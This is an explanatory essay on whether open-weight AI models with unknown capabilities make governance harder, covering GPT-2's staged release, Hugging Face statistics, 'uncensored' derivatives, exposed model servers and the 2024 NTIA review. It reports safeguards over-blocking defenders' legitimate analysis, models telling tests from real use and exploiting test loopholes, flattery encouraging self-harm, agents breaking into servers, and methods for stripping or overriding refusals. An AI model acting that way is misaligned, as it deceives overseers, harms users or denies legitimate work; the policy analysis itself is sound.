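# Widely available AI models with unknown capabilities: the argument that they make governance harder

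## The argument and its premises

Some developers of AI models publish them for anyone to download, copy and change. Others keep their models on their own computers and let people use them only over the internet. Public release has a long tradition in software and research. It gives people cheap access, allows outside scrutiny and reduces dependence on a few companies. Since about 2019, researchers and policy analysts have also developed an argument against it. Nobody, including the developer, knows everything a new model can do. If people find a dangerous ability after the release, the developer cannot take back the copies already downloaded, including any held by people who want to misuse the model.

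People who make this argument conclude that widely available AI models with unknown capabilities are harder to govern and raise the risk of catastrophe. Governance here means the laws, tests and company rules that keep AI from doing serious harm. It could get harder without a catastrophe becoming more likely, so the first conclusion could be true even if the second is false.

### Weights and the controls that go with them

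A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. In training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Training is expensive. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that running a finished model costs vastly less. Anyone who has the weights has the result of that spending. The file is also easy to pass around, since it is usually under 256 gigabytes, according to an estimate in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

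An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Many developers call such models "open source", although in software that term carries conditions that many AI licences do not meet. For example, Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence restricted commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Seger and colleagues disregard licence terms, sensibly reasoning that breaching a contract will not deter someone planning serious harm.

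A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or another provider. Users send requests and receive answers without access to the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home", whereas some companies control your dealings with the helper.

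Someone who has a copy of a model can also retrain it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small amount of data, which costs a small fraction of what the original training did. The existing model is called the base model, and the new one is called a derivative. Anderljung and colleagues give an example from March 2023, when researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

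Even without retraining, a model's apparent abilities depend on how people use it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Users found, for instance, that telling a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems, and a model with a calculator and a search engine does much better than the same model alone. Neither change alters the weights. A test therefore measures only the abilities that its elicitation brought out, and a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester elicited it poorly.

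Safeguards are the measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, place filters around them to block dangerous questions and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. How much of this survives publication is the practical difference between the two kinds of release:

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can examine requests and look for misuse | People run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight |
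| Account bans and identity checks | The developer can turn a user away | There may be no account to close |
| Filters | They run on the developer's servers | A user can switch them off |
| Oversight of fine-tuning | The developer can inspect the training data | Nobody needs to ask permission |
| Later fixes | They reach every user | They reach only the users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or restore an older version | Existing copies keep working |

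*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

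A recent example of monitoring involves Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. After people used it in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic said that it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse and had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model running on private machines could not have observed such use.

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is less sharp in practice than in the table. People can also use prompts to get around a hosted model's refusals. Many people use open-weight models through a provider's servers, where someone can still monitor their use, and, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, a model becomes much less accessible if the main providers and download sites drop it. But a determined user who has a copy can still run it. Restricted weights also sometimes leak. Meta gave LLaMA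 only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted the file on several websites.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Availability.* Many people hold the model, and its developer does not know who they all are.
2. *Ignorance.* At the time of release nobody fully knows what the model can do.
3. *Discovery.* Someone with bad intentions may find a dangerous capability, or hear of it from the person who did.
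4. *Irreversibility.* Nobody can then recall the model or repair every copy.
5. *Severity.* The harm could be catastrophic, on the scale of mass deaths or the lasting failure of vital systems.

Once a model is published, it is widely available and its release cannot be undone. The only good time to control it is therefore before publication, when the developer can still withhold it and a government can still demand tests. Unknown capabilities undermine this control, because a sound decision about publication depends on how well tests reveal what the model can do.

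There are decent reasons to think the tests fall short. Anderljung and colleagues say that a general-purpose model might be good at so many things that testing for all of them is nearly impossible. They add that particular skills can appear suddenly as models grow, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. If the weights are open, even better testing of the original model cannot fully solve the problem, because outsiders can fine-tune the model and connect it to other systems. Seger and colleagues point out that its range of behaviour can then shift in ways that no one could have tested beforehand.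 "Unknown capabilities" thus covers both unnoticed abilities in the published weights and abilities that someone adds later.

The argument that governance gets harder has four premises: the model is widely available, its capabilities are not fully known in advance, people who would misuse a capability learn of it, and the release cannot be reversed. Without any one of these, the problem is smaller and more familiar. If only the developer held the model, it could monitor for dangerous use and cut off the people responsible. If everyone knew the model's capabilities in advance, regulators could make an informed decision, though still a hard one. People with bad intentions can't misuse a capability they never find or hear about. And if the developer could repair every copy, a late discovery would leave people exposed only until the repair. The argument doesn't depend on how severe the harm is,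 since a model that turned out to be very good at writing spam would be just as hard to recall.

Such models could make governance harder without making it impossible. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that control is lost after a model is published, but argues that export controls can still work at the right points. Download sites and cloud providers offer other places to intervene.

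The conclusion that catastrophic risk rises depends on all five premises, and the premise about severity is an empirical claim that the other four don't support. In 2023 it was a forecast. Both Anderljung and colleagues and Seger and colleagues thought that models at the time had probably not reached the level of the most extreme risks. Casper and colleagues report that developers of hosted models have since described their systems as approaching critical thresholds, with open-weight models about six to twelve months behind. This makes the forecast more pressing, but developers' thresholds serve as warnings and don't measure how many deaths a model would cause.

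Even if all five premises hold, a release raises risk only if it lets people do more harm than they could without it, a test known as marginal risk. Turning a capability into harm also requires acting in the physical world, where attackers may lack skill or materials and defenders can intervene. The release may also help those defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced hosted models had wrongly classified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

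Seger and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that openness has helped defenders more than attackers in ordinary software, but they expect it to help attackers more as AI models improve. They argue that openness lets attackers disable safeguards and learn of exploits they would not easily have found, while research on a model's flaws is slow and expensive, and fixes are not simple to make and may not reach downstream users. These points are strongest when the flaw is in the model, and weaker when it is in other software and a defender can use the model to find and fix it. The Hugging Face investigation is an example of such help, though it is only one case.

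### Where the argument came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. With the right prompting it could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree, though it hadn't been trained for any of those tasks, and OpenAI called some of these results surprising. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller version and withhold the full weights because it was concerned about malicious use. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It also mentioned, in brackets, other applications "we can't yet anticipate", which is the earliest statement of the premise of ignorance covered here.

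Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic specialists in language processing as largely negative, with complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI conceded that others had the technical capacity to reproduce its results, but it hoped to gain time for discussion.

In May 2019 OpenAI moved from simply withholding the full model to what it called staged release, publishing a series of increasingly large models and pausing after each to see how people used it. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 percent of the full model's size, and the next was roughly a quarter. In August OpenAI released a version about half the full size and said it planned to publish the largest model within months unless misuse or a research partner's findings changed that plan. Neither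 did, and OpenAI released the full weights in November.

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual instances. People in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version, so the last increase in size seemed to add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy, and shown that these models could produce synthetic propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, and judged that rate too low to rely on alone.

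The record of GPT-2 favours the sceptics on severity, but the observations covered only nine months, during which the public had only the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The episode is better evidence for the other premises. Specialists turned a general text generator into a propaganda tool with only fine-tuning, and they did so after the first weights were already public.

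Staged release partly addresses the problem of not knowing what a model can do. The developer releases a series of models, each only somewhat stronger than the last, and learns from each one before releasing the next, although no release can be undone. This method fails if the weights leak early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted model in 2022.

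A different kind of surprise came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, put a model called GPT-4chan on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on millions of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for hateful and extremist content. He had also let it post on that board without telling the other users what it was. After protests, Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled it.

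According to Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the company's first terms of service, dated May 2021, contained very little about moderating uploads, and it wrote fuller policies only after the affair. They also explain that such a host is badly placed to judge a model because it often cannot see the data behind it, and troubling content may come to light only when people are already using the model widely.

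GPT-4chan was trained on hateful posts and predictably wrote more of them, and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. The case illustrates a narrower point, which is that developers can lose control over how a model is used once they release it. EleutherAI had made a general-purpose model, and an outsider with a provocative idea decided to use it this way. By the time anyone objected, the remaining control lay with a website whose operators had barely considered the question, and disabling the download page could not delete the copies people had already made.

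The argument took roughly its present form in 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. The paper names three problems. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and stay undetected, even after release. The "deployment safety problem" is that developers struggle to prevent misuse of any widely used model, including hosted ones. The "proliferation problem" is that models spread quickly, through publication, imitation or theft, to people whom no regulator can reach. The paper notes that these problems make one another worse, and that we may not learn how much it mattered to keep a model from spreading until it has already spread. It does not oppose open release as such, and calls it potentially an important public good. For the most capable models, it proposes safety standards,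 reporting to regulators and means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

Seger and colleagues applied the proliferation problem to publishing models. They wrote that release has no "undo" function, because a developer who issues a corrected version cannot make anyone install it, and those who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. They judged that open release had so far done more good than harm, but that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They recommended that any assessment before release cover what people could turn the model into by fine-tuning as well as what it does without modification.

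### A worked example of discovery

Of the five premises, the one about discovery is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the limits of testing: "You have to deploy it to a million people" before you discover some of a model's abilities. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a million people use a model with one dangerous feature that its developer missed. Each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, and 1,000 of them have bad intentions.

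If *n* people search independently and each has a chance *p* of finding the feature, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the whole million, this chance is about 99.995 percent, and on average ten people would find the feature. For the 1,000 with bad intentions, searching without help from the others, it is about 1 percent.

Once any finder publishes the discovery, all 1,000 have it. Even if each well-meaning finder has only a one in ten chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is still about 63 percent. In this example, the danger comes mostly from well-meaning people who share what they find, rather than from malicious people searching alone.

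Something similar has happened with methods for defeating safeguards. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used two open-weight models to develop an automatic way of overriding refusals, which also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers published their work, as security researchers commonly do.

The developer of a hosted model can repair it. Publishing a newly found feature alerts the developer as well as the 1,000, so if the developer closes the gap within a week, the 1,000 have the feature for at most a week. If the finder reports it privately, they may never have it at all. Having many curious users therefore helps, because their discoveries can lead to repairs. This doesn't work as well with an open-weight model, because the developer can issue a new version but the 1,000 can ignore it. Defenders may still be able to repair whatever the feature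 threatens, for example by fixing the software it can attack, but how much protection that gives depends on the kind of harm.

Because a release can't be undone, people also have longer to search for unknown capabilities. If the 1,000 keep their copies for ten years and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success every year, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. It would be higher still if elicitation methods improved during that time.

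The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone tries equally hard. A person with a harmful aim knows what to look for and may search for months, whereas ordinary users find things by accident while doing something else. If that makes each of the 1,000 a hundred times more likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of them finds the feature unaided rises from 1 percent to about 63 percent. The chance could also be lower than 1 percent if the search takes expertise that few of them have.

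The independence of users' attempts matters as much. Real users copy one another's prompts and follow the same guides, so a million people make fewer than a million independent attempts. If they fell into 10,000 equal groups, with everyone in a group trying the same things, the chance that anyone finds the feature would drop from near certainty to just under 10 percent. The expected number of finders would still be ten, but usually nobody would find the feature, and when one group did, all 100 of its members would.

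The 1 in 100,000 is the weakest figure in the example. If a model lacks the dangerous feature, the true value is zero no matter how many people search. A developer who could tell before release whether the value was zero or 1 in 100,000 would not need the calculation.

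## Hugging Face: how many models there are and what is known of them

A million people searching a single model is a simple case, because people have millions of models to choose from. Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection, so its records are a good test of the premises that models are widely available and that their capabilities are unknown.

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 at the start of October 2022, so the collection grew more than fortyfold in four years. According to AI World (2025), the first million took over 1,000 days from March 2022, when tracking began, and the second took 335. The third took about a year, which suggests that growth is now fast but fairly steady. The count was about 2.26 million at the end of 2025 and passed 3 million in August 2026,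 as the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reported in *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*. On these figures, Hugging Face gained about 3,100 models a day in 2026.

### What the count includes

An entry may be an existing model that someone has fine-tuned, merged with others by combining their weights, or compressed by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a laptop. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site, using the links that uploaders had declared between their models and the originals. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 146 derivatives. People made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression. The others descend from those 18, making five generations in all.

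Most entries may well be derivatives, but the declared links don't establish this. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links, enough for about one model in ten. That count excludes compressed copies, merges, and derivatives whose uploaders declared nothing.

Many entries also have little to do with catastrophic risk. The most downloaded model in the same data detects explicit images. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the number of text-generating models on the site at more than 200,000, and noted that even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. They object to treating such different models as one category, and they are right, because the total counts a tiny model that tidies up text the same as a model close to the best hosted ones.

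Downloads are very uneven too. In 2022, the 57 percent of models that had no documentation page drew less than 10 percent of downloads. The developer's own entry doesn't always show how widely a model has spread. In late October 2026, the entry for DeepSeek's newest model listed 117,000 downloads, while the entry for a research group's compressed copy listed 1.38 million. These figures also aren't counts of people, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time.

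The counter also leaves out models on other download sites, private copies, and models that Hugging Face has removed but people still have. Errors in the count don't affect the premise that capable models are widely available, which holds if many people have even one. The size of the collection matters more for the premise that the models' capabilities are unknown, since somebody would have to examine all those models.

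### What developers write down

Uploaders can describe a model in a model card, a page about its uses, performance and risks. Liang and colleagues analysed the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Only 42.8 percent of models had a card, and developers often left sections empty. Popular models were better documented, with longer cards.

By 2025, the share of models with a card had risen to 67 percent, according to Laufer and colleagues, but half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. A model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated.

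*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined what 100 of the site's model cards covered. More than 90 percent described the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. Roughly 60 percent mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20 percent discussed how to explain the model's outputs. The sample is small, but the pattern is believable because other developers need the technical details to run the model.

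A missing model card on a compressed copy matters little if the copy links to the original model and the original has a good card. To that extent, the number of missing cards overstates how little is known about the models. But even if every card were complete, dangerous abilities could remain unknown. Developers can document only what they have tested, and a person who compresses someone else's model over a weekend has no particular reason to test it for such abilities.

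### Models altered to drop refusals

Some uploaders alter models so that they stop refusing harmful requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the site for names, tags and cards containing words such as "uncensored", and by September 2025 had found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4 percent of the site. Together the entries had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One search term was "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models made for storytelling.

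Sokhansanj then gave 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The altered models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades for compliance matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7 percent of the time. The test did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone commit a crime.

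A newer count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original altered models separately from 8,164 compressed copies of them. 10a Labs reports that Lin and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,000 with a different method. The totals differ partly because some include copies. The best of these figures for the number of distinct altered models is 3,471, although it relies on an AI classifier whose work no human checked.

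Producers published about 89 original altered models a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates the work appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards. In late October 2026, a version of DeepSeek's newest model advertised as having no refusals was among the trending models on Hugging Face eleven days after DeepSeek last updated the original. An "uncensored" derivative of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was listed with 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the original.

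People can download altered AI models, and the tools for making them, from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub (WYSU, 2026). In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of such models. One member, Andy Ogles, described such software as available "on kind of the black market", though neither site is a black market.

10a Labs argues that taking down an original model does little, because other accounts and sites hold compressed copies. One account with 936 such copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain in circulation. That account and two others had made 52 percent of all the compressed copies, so acting against a few accounts would slow the spread more than pursuing over a thousand producers one by one.

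### Models on private machines

Outsiders mostly can't see what people do with a model after downloading it. One partial exception involves Ollama, a free program that many people use to run models. By default, only the user's own computer can reach Ollama, but changing a single setting opens it to the whole internet, and anyone who scans the internet can then find it.

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 exposed machines running AI models in 130 countries, as they reported in *Silent Brothers* in January 2026. SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys is a company that maps internet-connected machines. More than a third of the machines turned up only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76 percent of the observations. About 48 percent of all the machines offered tool use, meaning that the model could run code or operate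 other software as well as write text.

At least 201 machines used a standard set of instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, one of the researchers, reported in Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate* that 1,385 machines were set up for writing malware, developing ways to exploit software flaws, or other offensive security work. Some of these seemed to be running legitimate research tools, but he wrote that legitimate and malicious uses are practically indistinguishable from outside.

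The survey covers only machines that their owners left open to the internet, often perhaps without realising it. Someone planning a serious attack would presumably not leave theirs open. The count of 175,108 machines is therefore a minimum for private use and a poor guide to how much of that use is malicious. The survey does show how hard it would be to warn owners about a dangerous ability found after a model's release, since SentinelLABS could not tell what type of network nearly a fifth of the machines were on.

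### Tracing where a model came from

If a dangerous ability turned up in one model, investigators would want to know which others share it. The easiest method is to trace declared lineage. An uploader tags a model with the name of the one it derives from, and anyone can follow the tags back to earlier models, which is how Laufer and colleagues built their trees. This works only when uploaders add the tag and do so truthfully. The tags also miss relationships between models that a developer releases as separate originals, such as two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

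Some uploaders have a motive for leaving the tag out, because naming the parent makes a licence breach easy to spot. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in about 15 percent of them. Most of the changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence.

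When a model has no tag, researchers fall back on its name and technical settings. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3 percent of its entries, mostly compressed copies of models with invented names. Sokhansanj also found that the family of some altered models is concealed or hard to determine.

Uploaders have a harder time disguising a model's parent when investigators compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. An investigator who has both files can measure the distance, whatever the uploader called the new model. Checking every pair among 3.19 million models would take about five trillion comparisons, but checking a suspect model against a list of well-known base models is manageable.

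This method fails when the parent's weights aren't public, or when further training has changed the model's weights so much that they barely resemble the parent's. It can also find one parent and miss another. For example, DeepSeek made one of its models by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on text written by DeepSeek's own R1. Comparing the new model's weights with Llama's would reveal that connection, but not that the model learned its reasoning from R1.

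### Testing families instead of single models

Nobody can test 3,100 new models a day. Sokhansanj's test took only 50 requests per model, but Sokhansanj lacked the computing power to run it on all 8,608 entries and so tested a sample of 20. Tests for dangerous abilities need far more elicitation than 50 requests per model.

One reply is that nobody needs to test every model, because so many descend from a few families. Among the altered models and their copies that 10a Labs counted, 57 percent came from Western base models and 38 percent from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models made up 84 percent of the Western group where the base was known, and Alibaba's Qwen made up 80 percent of the Chinese group. Together, these four families account for nearly four-fifths of the total. On the exposed machines that SentinelLABS surveyed, Llama, Qwen and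 Gemma ranked first, second and third by every measure.

Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 declared fine-tunes. Of these, 79 percent were made directly from an original model, and the other 40,922 derive from a model that was itself a declared fine-tune. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

This makes the problem far smaller, though not as small as "four families" suggests. Each family includes several generations and many sizes, so a tester might have to examine dozens or hundreds of base models. The leading families also change. The share of new altered models and copies that were based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that most of the trending models created in 2025 were Chinese or derived from Chinese models. A testing programme that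 chose the leading American families in 2024 would soon have missed half of the supply.

How well a test of the base model predicts its descendants' abilities depends on how people modified them. Compression usually lowers accuracy slightly and adds no abilities, so the base model's score should be a reasonable ceiling. Removing refusals exposes abilities the base model already had, so a test of the base model covers this case if the testers got past the refusals.

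Fine-tuning on new material, by contrast, can give a model skills that its base lacked. Merging two models can combine abilities that nobody has tested together, and 10a Labs notes that people merge altered models with others to improve their reasoning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to flag the change. A developer's assurance that its original model behaves safely is therefore much less likely to hold for derivatives than a finding about what that model can do.

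Testing base models is still the best use of limited effort, and laws that set thresholds by training compute direct regulators to the same short list of models. Testing them would cover most of the collection, because most people who modify a model have ordinary purposes. This approach is weakest against someone who deliberately trains a model for harmful work and publishes nothing, which is the case that matters most to the argument about catastrophe.

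But the less a base model knows about a harmful task, the more data and expertise such a person needs to fine-tune it, and someone with plenty of both may not need the model. Testers can also check before release how much harmful capability such fine-tuning adds, as Seger and colleagues recommended, though only with the data and methods available at the time.

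## The 2024 US government review and the test of marginal risk

Testing a short list of base models is useful only if somebody has decided what result would justify stopping a release. The US government took up that question in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order gave the Department of Commerce 270 days to report on powerful models with widely available weights and recommend what to do about them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) prepared the report. It asked the public for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

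### The evidence in 2024

The order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, mounting powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control. The minimum size soon became outdated. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests, although only Llama 2 was big enough to meet the definition.

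NTIA relied largely on the comments and consultations, and on published research, most of which concerned models already released. It concluded that no model of the time, open or hosted, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It called the added risk of cyber attacks unclear, but thought attackers might gain most in the near term from help with phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money. It judged the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

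Thin evidence doesn't by itself favour waiting, so NTIA's case for waiting relied heavily on other reasons. A ban would have cut off research that could supply better evidence. It would have achieved little if other countries kept publishing models, and some commenters argued that the US constitution protects the sharing of model weights as free speech. NTIA also set out the case for restrictions, which might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want weapons and stop rival states from building on American work.

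The review recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act when a risk crossed one, if necessary by restricting weights. An appendix sketches how this could work for weapons. Officials would track how much education a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's schooling, and how hard the materials are to get, from licensed sellers to a local shop. If someone with a master's degree could make a weapon this way using materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

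The plan depended on having enough warning. Hosted models usually reach a new ability first, so testing them can suggest what open-weight models will be able to do months or years later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it, because restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open-weight model. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

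### What became of the plan

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A software industry representative said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that finished reports would probably stand unless agencies replaced them. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models but kept some of the evidence-gathering. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its section on federal evaluations of the national-security risks of advanced models. The government's testing centre, CAISI, can't issue regulations, as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* noted, so somebody else has to act on any danger it reports.

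In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told American AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applies "at least for now". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

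NTIA also wanted the government to test hosted models as an early warning about open-weight ones, so the programme could still supply part of what NTIA recommended. But the programme leaves out open-weight models themselves.

### The six steps

NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), dated the day after NTIA's request for comment, had set out how to assess that risk. Some of its 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which publish or host open-weight models, though according to the paper their views are not necessarily their employers'.

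The method has six steps and builds on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. The paper applies it to studies including Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023). In spear phishing, a scammer tailors each message to its victim.

1. *Name the threat.* The assessor says who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Hazell described scammers with little skill who plan the campaign and leave the writing to a model. This step was complete.
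2. *Describe the risk that exists anyway.* Scammers sent convincing emails long before language models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much harm they do to society, so Kapoor and colleagues counted this step as partly done.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Email services and operating systems already filter phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Hazell barely examined how well these filters work.
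4. *Give evidence of added risk.* The assessor compares the open-weight model with hosted models, older tools or some other reference point. Hazell did not analyse how scammers could use open-weight models to get past the filters.
5. *Ask how easily new defences could help.* Defenders can improve their filters, perhaps with AI. Hazell discussed some AI-based defences but not whether anyone needs them on top of the existing ones.
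6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The study assumed, for instance, that existing defences would fail, without saying so or considering what would follow if they held.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that Hazell's study doesn't show on its own that open-weight models make phishing worse, though they don't claim that he was wrong. Researchers could test for a worsening by comparing how many people, with the usual filters in place, fall for emails written with an open-weight model, with a hosted model and by hand. NTIA suggests that attackers might gain most in the near term from help with phishing, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model can make the emails cheaper to write without making many more of them succeed.

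Six of the seven earlier studies they graded were incomplete. The exception concerned AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which people were already producing with open-weight models. They graded the cyber-security part of Seger and colleagues' paper poorly because it described malware in very broad terms, identified no clear attackers, and gave no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any incident.

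The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and workable defences were scarce. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not much change the balance between attack and defence. Because they stated these assumptions, readers can see when the judgement needs another look. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Mythos was adept at finding such flaws and strictly limited its release, so the 2024 rating needs to be checked again before it is applied to current models.

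### Asking for evidence about the unknown

The argument about unknown capabilities challenges the first step of this method, which is to name a threat. Nobody can name a threat that depends on an ability nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't account for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks we have no prior understanding of. NTIA similarly conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the models were released.

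The problem is less serious when people know the threat and are unsure only how capable the model is, because testers can measure that capability if they elicit it properly. Even then, the meaning of "no evidence of added risk" depends on how well the model was tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a certain dangerous skill. A thorough test finds the skill in 80 percent of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. If a model passes, the chance that it has the skill falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. With a superficial test that finds the skill only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and with no test it stays at 10 percent. An assessor could truthfully report "no evidence" in all three cases. The statement of uncertainties in step six should show how thorough the testing was, but it is one of the steps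 that the graded studies often skipped.

NTIA's early-warning idea gives defenders of the framework a good partial answer. If an open-weight model matches the hosted models of a year ago, people have already spent a year finding out what such models can do, and testers know what to look for. This answer works only while open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. CNN reported in August 2026 that experts put them only months behind, and The Straits Times described Chinese open systems that rival the top American ones. Early warning also doesn't help with abilities that someone adds later by fine-tuning.

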